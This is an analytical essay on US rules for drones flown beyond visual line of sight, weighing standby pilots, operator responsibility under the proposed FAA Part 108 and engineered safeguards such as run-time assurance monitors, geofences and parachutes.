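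Crewed-aviation groups have mostly asked for better sensors rather than a standby pilot. AOPA wants every BVLOS drone to detect and avoid all crewed aircraft in all airspace, and agricultural pilots, balloonists, parachutists, aerial firefighters and others joined it in a statement asking for the same (AOPA, 2025). Vertical Aviation International wants overlapping systems that combine broadcast receivers with cameras or microphones (AIN, 2025). The Pilot Institute, a training company, wants autonomous Part 108 flights to use detect and avoid at all times (DroneXL, 2025). The business aviation group NBAA wants every aircraft to share its position. Drones could then avoid all of them, and the right-of-way rules could stay as they are.

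A fire department with a detector that reliably found crop dusters that don't broadcast their position would therefore meet most of these objections. The main difficulty is getting such a detector. AVweb's *Industry Groups Weigh In on FAA BVLOS Rulemaking* reports that some groups objected in the 2026 comments to the detectors' cost, complexity and limitations on small drones in cities.

Two cheaper substitutes for the standby pilot would leave gaps in the protection of crewed aircraft. The planned traffic-management service for drones only keeps them apart from one another, according to an Experimental Aircraft Association analysis reported by General Aviation News (2025). Portable beacons on crewed aircraft would help, but as currently proposed they signal only to other aircraft. AOPA points out that a drone would therefore need its own receiver on board, because a feed from ground stations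 would not include the beacons' signals.

### Situations nobody planned for

Designers can program a response only to situations they have thought of. The levee drone may have procedures for a low battery, strong wind and a lost link. But if volunteers gather under its route to fill sandbags, nothing has failed, so the drone keeps flying over them. A pilot would see the crowd and steer the drone away. ALPA's white paper treats handling the controls as a basic skill and puts far more weight on knowledge of weather and airspace and on "the ability to anticipate trouble".

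In 2023, a FedEx crew averted a collision with a Southwest airliner in Austin, Texas. The president of the pilots' union ALPA cited the event as proof that airliners need two pilots, in a statement reprinted by Aero Crew News. ALPA (2025) has since said there is "no safety rationale" for removing pilots from the flight deck. Both statements concern crews aboard the aircraft they fly, who can see out of the window and whose own lives are at risk, so they only indirectly support requiring a firefighter with a tablet to stand by to take over a drone.

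The example was also chosen because it was a success. A fair count would include accidents that pilots caused by intervening and emergencies that the automation would have handled equally well. Only the accident record can show how often a takeover helps.

Even a capable pilot needs practice and free attention to take over. The union coalition objects that Part 108 would require five hours of supervised flight experience, while other commercial operations require at least 25. In its 2022 dissent, ALPA opposed a rule allowing one pilot to supervise several drones because nobody knew whether two, four or eight was a safe number, and it suggested research first. The FAA allowed the hospital in Paterson up to four drones per pilot.

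One recent accident supports a narrower version of the argument. On October 1, 2025, two Amazon delivery drones, each weighing over 50 pounds, hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, within minutes of each other. AOPA declined to guess the cause but thought the repetition suggested a systemic problem. Whatever the cause, someone who learned of the first crash might have been able to stop the second drone, but only with authority over the whole fleet and a way to call a drone back. That role is closer to the fire chief's than to the standby pilot's.

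### Easy to impose, inspect and remove

The last argument is implicit in how the FAA writes certificates. A condition requiring a standby pilot takes a few lines, and an inspector can check it by asking for the pilot's name and certificate. Checking an automated replacement means examining software, sensors and test results. An unnecessary pilot wastes some of the operator's money on wages, but someone may die if the FAA drops the pilot too early. A cautious regulator would therefore require a pilot at first and remove the condition as experience accumulates.

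The union coalition wants to keep commercial drones flown beyond visual line of sight below 400 feet and out of controlled airspace "until sufficient data exists". It would also limit flights over people to drones of 55 pounds or less while the FAA builds a case for larger ones. The FAA can relax conditions gradually, as it did when it dropped the requirement for a separate observer on simple flights.

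The cost of keeping a pilot ready depends on the operation. The fire department pays for twenty minutes of a firefighter's time. By January 2022 the delivery company Zipline had made over 250,000 deliveries and flown more than 17 million miles, according to its ballot in the FAA collection. That is about 68 miles per delivery. At 60 miles per hour, one pilot per drone would mean over an hour of a pilot's time for every package. Zipline itself objected to a related rule, which required observers every few miles. It said that rule did little for safety while "gutting the economic viability of drones".

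An inspector can confirm that a pilot was present, but not that the pilot was paying attention. The FAA can waive a condition for one operator, but it needs a new rule to lift the condition for everyone. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the FAA had published its proposed rule nearly 11 months late and then missed its deadline for the final version. On December 8, 2026, the final version was still under the White House review that began in July.

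Requiring a standby pilot also makes it harder to learn when the requirement can be dropped. If a pilot attends every flight, nobody sees what the drone would have done alone, unless the operator records each intervention and works out what would have happened without it. The union coalition does not specify how much data would be enough, and without such a figure a temporary requirement can easily become permanent.

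### When the pilot sees only a screen

All four arguments are easiest to accept when the pilot is at the levee. ALPA conceded that a remote pilot can, "by definition", react only to malfunctions that the system reports, whereas a pilot on board may smell smoke or feel a vibration before any warning light comes on. The union concluded that something else must replace this lost margin of safety.

ALPA overstated the point a little, since a remote pilot might notice the drone drifting on the map or see something odd in the video. But once the drone is out of sight, most of what the pilot knows about its condition comes from the drone itself. If the regulator lacks evidence that the drone works properly, it also lacks evidence that the drone will report its own faults. The pilot's commands also arrive after a delay that depends on the control link. The case for accepting a pilot in place of airworthiness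 evidence is therefore much weaker than when the pilot can see the drone.

The lookout duty is affected most. Wallace's team also recorded video from the quadcopter as the Cessna flew towards it. Thirty seconds before the aircraft met, the Cessna was almost invisible, even with its landing lights flashing. At ten seconds its shape was generally clear, but the FAA recommends allowing a pilot in a cockpit roughly 12.5 seconds to react. Ten seconds might be enough for a quadcopter, which can drop faster than an aeroplane can turn. However, the levee drone's camera would be pointing at the levee, so the pilot might not see an approaching aircraft.

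ALPA accepts that a drone must rely on electronics to detect other aircraft, and wants the drone to keep avoiding them on its own if the control link fails. Equipment that can do this could also avoid aircraft while the link is working, leaving the remote pilot as a second check. The pilot still adds something if the control station receives information that the drone does not, such as a radar feed.

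The argument from unforeseen situations is stronger, because news of trouble often comes from a source other than the drone. A crop duster might phone the fire department to say that he will be spraying beside the levee at nine. Somebody has to take the call, understand what it means and keep the drone on the ground. The department therefore needs a person who is reachable and has the authority to stop the flight, but that person does not need to watch the screen or be able to fly by hand.

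The practical argument changes least. Keeping a pilot ready may even become cheaper, because a pilot at the station can cover distant sites on the same day without driving between them. Inspection becomes harder, because an inspector at the levee would find only a drone and would have to visit the station or read its logs to learn whether anyone had been watching.

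## The case for making the operator responsible instead of a pilot

Under Part 108, which the FAA proposed in August 2025, drones could fly out of sight with no remote pilot. The organisation running the flights would be responsible for them, through a supervisor and usually a second person who watches the drones on a screen. Much of the drone industry likes the idea, although many companies dislike how the FAA has written it. Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* reports that industry leaders praised moving risk management from individual pilots to organisations, especially those with large fleets. *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, by the drone industry's trade association, AUVSI, blames the current "patchwork of waivers and exemptions" for keeping operations small.

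Supporters argue that a pilot for every drone costs too much, and that the pilot controls only a small part of what makes a flight safe.

### What one pilot per aircraft costs

With one pilot per drone, every hour of flight takes an hour of a pilot's time. If one person oversees five drones, an hour of flight takes 12 minutes of staff time, and with twenty drones it takes 3 minutes. The table applies these ratios to a delivery of 68 miles, Zipline's average distance, at 60 miles per hour, and assumes that staff time costs $40 an hour.

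| Drones per person | Staff hours per flight hour | Staff time per delivery | Staff cost per delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 68 minutes | $45 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 14 minutes | $9 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 3 minutes | $2 |

Few people would pay $45 for supervision alone to have lunch delivered, so a delivery company can't do much business if each drone needs its own supervisor. Going from one drone per person to five saves $36 per delivery, but going from five to twenty saves only another $7. A company that asks for the higher ratio is asking the regulator to accept four times as many aircraft per person for about a fifth of the saving from the first increase.

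The figures also hold only if every drone is in the air. If a person may oversee twenty drones but on average only five are flying, the company pays as much for supervision per flying drone as it would at a ratio of 1:5. The fire department would save no staff time on a single levee flight, because somebody has to watch for twenty minutes whatever the permitted ratio. Flying six levees at once would take twenty minutes of one person's time instead of two hours.

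The cost of pilots can also affect safety. In a comment on the proposal, Furchtgott-Roth (2025) of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, points out that agricultural aviation in the United States had 60 accidents in 2024, 13 of them fatal. If drones did some of the crop spraying, fewer pilots would be at risk, and a rule that makes drones too expensive keeps pilots doing that work. This reasoning applies only where a drone replaces something more dangerous. A drone carrying a burrito mostly replaces a car, and the levee drone may replace a firefighter on foot.

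### What the organisation controls

The department, not the pilot at the levee, probably chose the drone, wrote its maintenance schedule and decided when to install new software. Yet Part 107 makes the individual pilot responsible, even one flying for a company, as DroneLife (2025) notes. Making the organisation responsible puts the duty on whoever sets the budget and can fix the problem.

An organisation can also notice patterns that a single pilot can't. If a drone's compass drifts, the pilot lands it and perhaps reports the fault. A company that keeps records of 400 flights can see that the same compass model has drifted on five drones since the last software update, and ground the fleet.

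The FAA's main reason is automation. In preamble passages quoted by DroneXL (2025), it argues that the industry now relies more on technology than on human intervention, so it wants to "shift certain operating responsibilities from individuals to organizations", which it calls a corporate responsibility model. Under Part 107, by contrast, the FAA relies on the pilot's knowledge of the regulations and looks less closely at the drone's reliability. Commercial UAV News makes a similar comparison with commuter and charter flights, whose operators must install radios and weather radar because the pilot needs them, whereas under Part 108 the equipment would do the work itself.

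This partly answers the argument that a pilot compensates for missing evidence about the aircraft, because Part 108 would require some of that evidence. Manufacturers would test each design against industry standards and declare that it complies. According to Pilot Institute, they would also have to collect flight data and keep it for at least two years. Operators would report their flight hours every month. FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* also lists reports of unplanned landings, lost communication, loss of control and any damage above $500. But most of this information would arrive after flights had begun, and the transport unions oppose self-certification of the kind manufacturers would use.

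Furchtgott-Roth adds that staff on the ground can get help in an emergency and work under closer supervision than a pilot alone in a cockpit. She also considers drones less hazardous because they carry nobody and would weigh no more than 1,320 pounds (600 kilograms). A typical quadcopter is less hazardous, but 1,320 pounds is about the weight of a small two-seat aeroplane with people aboard, so her argument is weaker for the heaviest drones.

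### Permits and certificates

Part 108 would offer two kinds of approval, one of which is a permit for simpler operations, with limits on fleet size, aircraft weight and the number of people nearby. Each permit would last 24 months and cover one of eight purposes. The FAA sorts areas into five categories of population density. In Pilot Institute's summary, Category 1 is more than a mile from any group of ten or more people, Category 3 is within a mile of a group of 25 or more, and Category 5 is within half a mile of 2,500 or more.

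| Permit | Most aircraft | Heaviest aircraft | Densest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package delivery | 100 | 55 lb | 3 |
| Agriculture | 10 | 1,320 lb | 1 |
| Aerial surveying | 25 | 110 lb | 3 |
| Civic interest | 25 | 110 lb | 3 |
| Training | 10 | 1,320 lb | 1 |
| Demonstration | 50 | 110 lb | 2 |
| Flight test | No limit | 1,320 lb | 1 |
| Recreation | 1 | 55 lb | 3 |

An operator that wanted a bigger fleet, heavier drones or flights over denser areas would need a certificate. The FAA would examine and supervise the operation more closely. The operator would need a training programme and a safety management system, a formal procedure for finding hazards, reducing them and checking that the measures work. With a certificate, a delivery company could fly drones of up to 110 pounds, for example, and a survey company could fly drones of up to 1,320 pounds.

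Both kinds of operator would still need the FAA's approval for each area. They would have to describe its boundaries, the take-off and landing sites and the rough number of daily flights, and show that they have radio coverage and a procedure for lost links. Pilot Institute gives the example of a pipeline company that could replace 20 waivers with one certificate. But a coalition of operators told the FAA that approving every area "effectively becomes another waiver system", according to the law firm DLA Piper's review of the comments, *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025). The pipeline company's paperwork would shrink only if the FAA approved large areas or approved them quickly.

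The levee flights would fit best under the civic interest permit, which covers disaster response. The permit requires a government contract, so the likely holder is a company working for the county. Pilot Institute reports that the FAA does not intend the permit to replace the COAs of public agencies, so the fire department could presumably keep its COA and its pilot. The permit holder would probably need a new drone, because the proposal accepts only aircraft made in the United States or in countries that have a US airworthiness agreement covering drones. DLA Piper notes that no such agreement exists.

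### The supervisor and the flight coordinator

Every permit except the recreational one would require an operations supervisor, who would make sure flights comply with the rules and staff have the right training. The supervisor could qualify through training, experience or expertise. The FAA would not issue a certificate for the job, so the operator would have to judge whether the person is qualified.

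The flight coordinator's role is closer to the standby pilot's. According to the FAA's fact sheet, coordinators would directly oversee the aircraft and intervene when necessary for safety. They too would need no pilot certificate, but they would have to pass a security check, work no more than 14 hours a day and 50 a week, and have ten hours of continuous rest before reporting for duty.

A coordinator would need five hours of supervised experience with the particular model of drone within the past year, which could be fifteen uneventful levee flights of twenty minutes each. Pilot Institute compared this with the training of airline dispatchers, who plan and follow flights from the ground. Dispatchers need an FAA certificate and 200 hours of instruction, DroneXL reported. Pilot Institute wants coordinators to hold a Part 107 certificate with an extra rating for autonomous flight. Furchtgott-Roth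 replies that "licensing by itself does not improve safety" and often protects people who already have licences. She may be right about licences in general, but a written exam costs little compared with a drone and would at least show that the coordinator can read an airspace map.

Under the proposal, as DroneXL explains it, a drone needs a coordinator only if the manufacturer's operating instructions call for one. The company selling the drone could therefore decide, with the FAA's agreement, that nobody needs to monitor it in flight. The FAA's fact sheet lists the coordinator as a requirement for certificate holders without mentioning this exception.

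### How many drones one person may oversee

The proposal sets no general limit on the number of drones per coordinator. The manufacturer would publish a ratio of coordinators to drones in the operating instructions. *The BVLOS Rulemaking*, a white paper by an aviation lawyer (Nilsson, 2025), reports that under proposed section 108.210(b) the operator could not assign more aircraft than the coordinator can safely manage in both normal and emergency conditions. The FAA would also assess case by case any plan to fly several drones. A manufacturer's ratio of 1:20 would thus be a maximum, and a careful operator might use 1:8 on a day with thunderstorms.

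Each of these checks has a weakness. A high ratio helps sell drones, so the manufacturer has a reason to be optimistic. The operator knows its own staff and airspace better but saves money by using the highest ratio allowed. The FAA needs a method for judging the ratio. A report by Anzen for the agency outlines one: list the tasks that operators perform, work out a ratio from them, and test that ratio in simulations and flights.

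A coordinator overseeing twenty drones may receive a second alert while still handling the first. If each drone needs help once in 100 flight hours and each alert takes three minutes to handle, the chance of this is roughly 1%. With five drones, it is about 0.2%. Either figure might be acceptable if the drones can hover or land by themselves while they wait.

But the calculation treats the faults as independent. A thunderstorm, a satellite navigation failure or a bad software update could affect all twenty drones at once, which would be harder to handle than two simultaneous alerts. If the coordinator had three minutes to deal with them all, that would leave nine seconds for each drone. An operator with many drones per coordinator therefore needs a single command that lands every drone safely, or drones that can land safely on their own.

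The FAA already lets some operators use one pilot for several drones. Delivery companies fly under Part 135, the rules for commuter and on-demand air carriers, with exemptions from requirements written for aircraft with a pilot on board. Some exemptions let one pilot oversee several drones, and the FAA sets the number for each operation. Outside delivery, the hospital in Paterson has a waiver for four drones per pilot. In Europe, EASA issued guidance in 2025 on "multiple simultaneous operations", in which one remote pilot is in charge of several drones.

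These arrangements show that regulators will let one person watch more than one drone, but they only partly support Part 108, because the people watching the drones in Paterson and under the American delivery exemptions are certificated pilots. Part 108 would both raise the number of drones per person and lower the qualifications that person needs. If accidents increased, the FAA would have trouble telling which change had caused the increase.

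### The limits on manual control

In 2013 the FAA allowed drones into shared airspace only if a pilot could intervene directly, whereas the proposed Part 108 would keep out drones that a pilot can fly by hand. Section 108.810(a), which Furchtgott-Roth quotes, would require the aircraft to be stable and controllable with its automated controls, "without manual flight control being necessary or available". The words "or available" caused most of the trouble, because they would prevent a manufacturer from keeping the joysticks as a backup.

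The preamble rules out sticks, throttles, rudder pedals and the hand controllers that hobbyists use. Buttons, knobs and touchscreens are allowed only for simple commands such as changing speed, altitude or heading.

DLA Piper reports that industry groups and many operators thought this in effect ruled out traditional piloting. They argued that it removed human intervention as a last safeguard and would ground existing operations that depend on skilled pilots. Greg Reverdiau, a founder of Pilot Institute, said in a Commercial UAV News webinar that "there is no room for a pilot in the loop". Aloft, which makes software for drone operators, told the FAA that most current flights out of sight combine automation with human control.

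The proposal would end hands-on flying, but it would still allow intervention. The FAA's 2017 order on experimental drones required that a pilot be able to change the speed, altitude, heading or route, and Part 108 would let a coordinator change at least the first three. If a helicopter approached, for example, the coordinator could order the drone to descend. So the proposal reverses the 2013 condition only if "direct" intervention meant steering with control sticks. But if the manufacturer's instructions don't call for a coordinator, there might be nobody to intervene.

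Removing the manual control sticks would matter most when the automation can no longer locate the drone. Pilot Institute complained that the simplified controls would prevent manual flight after a satellite navigation failure. A pilot within sight of the drone could land it by eye after such a failure. A coordinator 30 miles away would have to steer by video, which may be harder than letting the drone land itself. Manual control is therefore much more useful within sight of the drone than on the flights Part 108 is meant for.

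A coordinator with five hours' experience may fly worse than the autopilot, and a coordinator steering one drone stops watching the other nineteen. These are reasons to restrict who may fly manually and when, but they don't explain why a drone with manual controls should be ineligible, particularly when the waiver for Paterson lets a certificated pilot fly manually as necessary.

Furchtgott-Roth, who supports the corporate responsibility model, thinks the ban is also unlawful. Congress told the FAA to set standards for "remote pilots or UAS operators" that take into account varying levels of automation. The FAA could reply that the word "or" lets it choose operators. It would struggle more to explain how a rule for highly automated drones takes varying levels into account. She adds that other countries with rules for flight out of sight seem to allow piloted drones, and mentions Canada's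 new pilot and operator certifications.

The complaint has sharpened because the FAA also plans to stop issuing Part 107 waivers for flight out of sight. Pilots who fly by hand under these waivers would have no obvious alternative. An industry speaker in Autonomy Global's *Drone Policy Update* warned that they would have to buy completely new drones. Pilot Institute backs a different plan, based on what the FAA has learned from existing waivers, that would still allow low-risk flights with a pilot. The corporate model would remain for delivery fleets, but a county or a small survey company could keep its pilot.

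### Where the rule stands

None of this is law yet. The FAA missed the December 7, 2026 deadline, which fell 16 months after it published the proposal. The White House has had the final rule since July 10. Ryan reported that on the day of the deadline, AUVSI called on the government to publish the rule together with Part 146, which covers the companies that supply traffic data to drones.

The final rule may differ from the proposal. DroneXL points out that the FAA dropped a requirement for drones to report their identity over the internet from an earlier proposal after people objected. The ban on manual control has drawn enough criticism that the FAA might drop it too. Until the rule is final, operators still need waivers, exemptions or COAs, and an application based on the flight coordinator role would have no rule to support it.

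### Who answers for a flight that nobody pilots?

For ordinary flights, section 91.3 of the federal aviation regulations makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft's operation and the final authority over it. In an emergency that demands immediate action, the pilot may break the flight rules as far as the emergency requires.

The FAA's preamble describes the Part 108 supervisor in almost the same words as a pilot in command, as "directly responsible for and the final authority as to" safe and secure operation. But the supervisor's authority covers all the operator's drones, while a pilot in command is responsible for one aircraft. A delivery company with a permit could have a hundred drones, and its supervisor might be away when one of them gets into trouble.

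Under international law, a government may authorise a flight that nobody pilots, as long as it protects other aircraft. Article 8 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, forbids pilotless aircraft to fly over a country without that country's special authorisation, and it obliges each country to control their flights so that they don't endanger civil aircraft. The UN agency for civil aviation reads "pilotless" as having no pilot in command on board, which includes both remotely controlled and fully autonomous aircraft. The treaty doesn't specify who within the operating company is responsible for the flight, and it has little bearing on a drone flight over a county's levee.

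Engineers have so far dealt with a narrower part of the problem. *A Safety Intent-Based Application of Part 23 "Pilot" and "Flightcrew" Requirements*, from the international standards organisation ASTM, explains how designs without a pilot on board can meet the purpose of design rules that mention one. It does not cover command authority. ASTM has separately proposed distinguishing authority, responsibility and accountability, which the law gives together to the pilot in command. In ordinary usage, authority is the power to decide, responsibility is the duty to do a task, and accountability is having to answer for the result. An organisation can hold some of these more easily than others.

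The fire department can set wind limits and approve routes in advance, but a specific person has to answer when a crop duster pilot calls. That person must be able to end the flight without asking a supervisor, who may be in a meeting.

A pilot in command also has some protection that a coordinator would lack. If the chief orders the flight to continue, the pilot can refuse and cite a federal regulation. A coordinator could cite only the company's manual and perhaps appeal to a manager, so the person who knows the most about the flight might have little power to stop it. An operator could reduce this problem with a written rule that anyone on duty may land a drone, that nobody may overrule the decision until the drone is on the ground, and that nobody will lose pay for a landing that proves unnecessary.

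Tasks are easier to divide when the operator is responsible instead of a pilot. One person can check the batteries, another can review the route and a third can watch the flight. An organisation may do these tasks better than a pilot working alone. European law already requires operators of autonomous flights to assign the pilot's tasks for each phase of the flight.

Without a pilot, a task can end up with nobody responsible for it, especially when several companies are involved. An operator may buy traffic information from a data service, and Nilsson notes that this service may rely on vendors outside its direct control. If the feed stops, the data company may expect the operator to land its drones while the operator expects the data company to switch to a backup. A pilot in command would have to resolve this whatever the contracts said. If there is no pilot, the operator needs to decide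 beforehand who notices that the feed has stopped, how quickly, and what that person or the drone does next.

An organisation is often the better party to hold responsible for damage, because it can buy insurance and usually has more money than an individual pilot. The FAA can also take away its permit, which would be a stronger penalty than suspending one pilot but a less targeted one. Grounding a delivery fleet might leave a hospital without supplies, so the FAA could hesitate where it would readily have acted against an individual.

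A contributor to Commercial UAV News objects to making "organizations" responsible instead of "people", and compares it with earlier self-regulation in banking. The worry is that a company will treat penalties as a business expense while no individual has much to lose. Part 108 partly addresses this by requiring a named supervisor. But if the supervisor can't hire staff, delay a contract or ground the fleet, they can be blamed for problems they have little power to prevent.

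Airlines show how organisational accountability can work. They must name an accountable executive who controls the money and staff needed for safe operation, and the FAA can inspect their safety management. But every airliner also has a captain with final authority over the flight, so the airlines' good safety record does not show that a responsible organisation is enough by itself. For a levee flight, the closest equivalent would be a chief who is responsible for the programme and a named person on each shift who can land the drone, whether or not that person holds a pilot certificate.

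The corporate model makes least sense for very small operators. Nilsson reports that a certificate holder who performs every function alone would be exempt from several of the safety management requirements. That is reasonable because a one-person company has no other staff to meet with, but the whole flight would again depend on one individual, who would no longer need a pilot certificate.

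## The case for engineered safeguards in place of the pilot

Even if an organisation is responsible for the levee flight, someone or something still has to do the pilot's work, such as keeping the drone over the levee and away from a crop duster. Many safety engineers think that equipment can do much of this work, and that a regulator should ask how reliably an operation performs each task, whether it uses a person or a machine.

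### Rules about pilots are rules about hazards

In its paper on safety intent, ASTM applies this view to the US airworthiness rules for small aeroplanes, many of which mention a pilot or flight crew. It argues that regulators wrote each of these rules to prevent a particular hazard, and mentioned the pilot because they assumed that every aeroplane had one on board. For example, one rule exists so that the crew can put out a fire without leaving their seats. Fire is still a hazard on an aircraft with nobody on board, but a hand-operated extinguisher is useless there, so the designer can meet the purpose of the rule with an automatic detector and extinguisher.

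About 40% of the rules ASTM examined concern information passing to or from the crew. These rules can apply to the ground station if a person on the ground still has a task to do, but they don't apply if no human has the task, because there is nobody to inform.

This reasoning makes it possible to remove the pilot, but not easy. Engineers classify each possible failure by how much harm it would do, then limit how often it may happen. They can classify a failure as less serious if a pilot could deal with it. In ASTM's example, a failure that is "Minor" because of the pilot is allowed to happen about once in 1,000 flight hours. Without the pilot, the same failure might be "Catastrophic", with a limit of once in 10 million hours. The designer would have to make the failure 10,000 times rarer or add another safeguard that limits the harm. ASTM uses the example to argue against a proposal to tighten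 every limit tenfold for uncrewed aircraft, which would be too strict for failures where the pilot never made a difference and far too lenient for those where the pilot was the main protection.

Several contributors to the paper work for companies that develop uncrewed aircraft, such as Wisk and Reliable Robotics, so they have an interest in finding the existing rules sufficient. But they concede that the designer has to show that the list of functions is complete, and that no industry guideline explains how to do that for the variety of conditions an aircraft may meet. Pilots do many things that nobody has written down, and a department would have to write them down before replacing the firefighter at the mat.

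### How run-time assurance works

Aviation normally relies on design-time assurance, in which engineers show before the first flight that each piece of software and hardware will do its job. They document the requirements, review the design and test the result. This is expensive for complex software, and may be impossible for a purchased autopilot if its maker won't release the source code.

Another safeguard is run-time assurance, in which the designer leaves the complex software unproven and adds a simple, proven system that takes over when the complex software misbehaves. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, traces the idea to a 1998 paper that named it the Simplex architecture. The computer scientist Lui Sha developed it in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the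 safety of one and the features of the other.

ASTM turned the idea into a standard for drones, F3269, in 2017. The current edition is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). On the levee drone, the arrangement would work as follows:

1. An unproven controller, which ASTM calls the complex function, plans the route and steers.
2. An input manager checks the sensor data. It rejects impossible values, such as a compass heading of 400 degrees, and compares measurements with one another. If the satellite position jumps 200 metres in a second while the accelerometers register nothing, it marks the position as unreliable.
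3. A safety monitor continuously compares the drone's behaviour, or the controller's commands, with a threshold that the designer has set.
4. When the drone crosses the threshold, a switch disconnects the controller and connects a backup. Only one of them may command the drone at any time.
5. The backup, or recovery function, does something simple such as braking and hovering. If the controller's output becomes acceptable again, the monitor may return control to it.

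The designer must prove every part except the controller. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that these parts need the same level of assurance that the controller's job would otherwise have required. There is much less to prove, though, because "brake and hover" is far simpler than "inspect the levee". The manufacturer can also improve the controller later with less need to repeat the approval.

ASTM allows a person to serve as either the unproven controller or the backup. Test programmes often use a safety pilot as a backup, which Nagarajan and colleagues call a "catch-all recovery function". The firefighter at the mat has much the same role and can respond to almost anything, but nobody has proved how reliably. An engineered replacement would consist of several backups, each proven for a particular kind of problem.

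### When the monitor must act

A monitor must hand control to the backup before the drone crosses a boundary, so the designer has to define a safe set and a switching condition. The safe set contains every state of the drone (its position, speed, height and so on) that is within acceptable limits. The switching condition determines when the backup must take over so that the drone never leaves the safe set. For example, a drone five metres inside the boundary and flying towards it at 15 metres per second is still in the safe set, but no backup can stop it in time.

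For a drone flying straight at a boundary, the monitor must switch when the measured distance falls to

v²/2a + vt + e

where v is the speed, a is the braking deceleration, t is the delay before braking starts and e is the largest error in the measured position. Suppose the drone flies at 15 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s², with a delay of 0.5 seconds and a position error of up to 3 metres. It needs 22.5 metres to brake, travels 7.5 metres during the delay and may be 3 metres closer to the boundary than it appears. The monitor must therefore act 33 metres before the boundary.

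| Speed | Braking | Delay | Position error | Monitor must act at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 2.5 m | 2.5 m | 3 m | 8 m |
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 5 m | 3 m | 18 m |
| 15 m/s | 22.5 m | 7.5 m | 3 m | 33 m |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | 10 m | 3 m | 53 m |

Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so a slower drone can fly much closer to the edge. The stopping distance also depends on the worst conditions the operator allows. If a tailwind cuts the braking to 3 m/s², a drone flying at 15 m/s needs 48 metres to stop instead of 33. The delay has to include everything from the sensor reading to the moment the backup takes effect, and ASTM requires the designer to measure it. If a person took four seconds to react, a drone flying at 15 m/s would travel 60 metres before it began braking.

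Setting the threshold too early also causes problems. If the department wants photographs from a point 10 metres inside the boundary, the monitor will interrupt every approach faster than about 6 m/s. The drone might then switch repeatedly between the controller and the backup, because the backup stops it, the monitor returns control, and the controller heads for the same point again. ASTM tells designers to prevent this "chattering" and to set an acceptable rate of false alarms.

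The calculation is valid only in conditions where both the monitor and the backup work. The designer identifies the conditions in which some monitor can detect the problem and those in which some backup can handle it. ASTM defines the system's coverage as the overlap, and the operator may use the system only within it. If the monitor works at night but the backup needs a camera to land, the system doesn't cover night flights. Nagarajan and colleagues say the designer can either add a monitor or backup that fills such a gap or prohibit flight in those conditions.

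### How often the arrangement fails

An accident of the kind that the monitor guards against requires two failures. The controller has to do something dangerous, and then the monitor or the backup has to fail as well. So

accident rate = controller failure rate × chance that the monitor or backup also fails, given that the controller has failed

Suppose the controller heads out of bounds once in 1,000 flight hours, and the monitor or backup fails in one of every 1,000 such cases. The drone would then leave its area once in a million flight hours. A department can reach the same rate with a poor controller and an excellent monitor, but ASTM advises against using run-time assurance to make up for a badly designed controller.

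The words "given that the controller has failed" matter because one fault can make both the controller and the monitor fail. Suppose a wrong satellite position causes one in ten of the controller's failures, and the monitor uses the same receiver. In those cases the drone flies out of bounds while the monitor calculates that it is inside. The second term rises from 0.001 to about 0.1, so the drone leaves its area once in 10,000 hours instead of once in a million, even though the monitor's software is no worse than before.

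Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues warn in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand* that engineers can't simply multiply the failure probabilities of two software channels. Testing each channel separately, however thoroughly, doesn't reveal how often they fail together. Extra copies of the same autopilot help even less. Three identical units with majority voting can survive a broken circuit board, but any programming error will be in all three. *GURU* (2026), which applies the Simplex pattern to teams of AI agents, cites experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where faults common to every identical copy are the main concern. The usual defence is to build the second channel differently.

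A very simple monitor allows a stronger argument. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a complex channel backed by one so simple that it may contain no faults at all. The pair can fail only if the simple channel has a fault, and in that case a cautious analyst can assume that it fails whenever the complex one does. The chance that both fail is then at most the complex channel's chance of failure multiplied by the chance that the simple one has a fault. If those chances are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, the chance that both fail is at most 1 in 100,000 each time the system has to act.

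This favours a monitor that does little more than compare a distance with a threshold. Such a simple monitor doesn't solve the sensor problem, because even a faultless program will calculate the wrong distance if it receives the wrong position. The designer still needs a second source of position that fails for different reasons. A second satellite receiver won't do, since one jammer can disable both.

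The estimate must also include accidents that the safeguards cause, because a safeguard that reacts too readily can be worse than the failure it prevents. On Boeing's 737 MAX, an automatic function pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and false readings led to two fatal crashes. Suppose that a small drone's parachute opens needlessly once in 2,000 hours and that one in 100 of these descents hurts somebody. That is one injury in 200,000 hours, five times the rate at which the drone with independent sensors left its area.

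### Safeguards for a small drone

Designers of crewed aircraft try above all to prevent crashes, because there are people on board. *Towards a New Paradigm of UAV Safety* (Afman, Ciarletta and colleagues, 2018) argues that a drone may crash as long as it doesn't hit anyone, so designers should aim to make it "safe-to-crash". Several of the available safeguards take this approach.

Geofencing works no matter why the drone strays, even if the cause is a badly drawn route or a pilot's mistake. It doesn't protect people inside the boundary, and it depends on knowing where the drone is. A fence that limits only horizontal position won't stop a drone from climbing into a helicopter's path.

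**Automatic landing-site selection** gives the drone somewhere to land when it can still fly but shouldn't continue, for example because its battery is low. It doesn't help if the motors have stopped. The simplest version chooses the nearest site from a list that the operator has surveyed. The list is easy to check, but someone may have parked on the site since the survey. A drone that uses its camera to find a clear patch can avoid parked cars, at least in daylight. However, the software that recognises people and cars usually relies on machine learning, which makes it much harder to verify than a list.

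Parachutes help when the motors or battery fail. Ignoring air resistance, a two-kilogram drone that falls from 200 feet hits the ground at about 35 m/s, with roughly 1,200 joules of energy. A parachute that slows it to 5 m/s cuts this to 25 joules. But the descent takes about 12 seconds, and an 8 m/s wind would carry the drone nearly 100 metres in that time, perhaps off the levee and onto a road. The parachute also needs height to open, and a drone falling from ten metres reaches the ground in 1.4 seconds.

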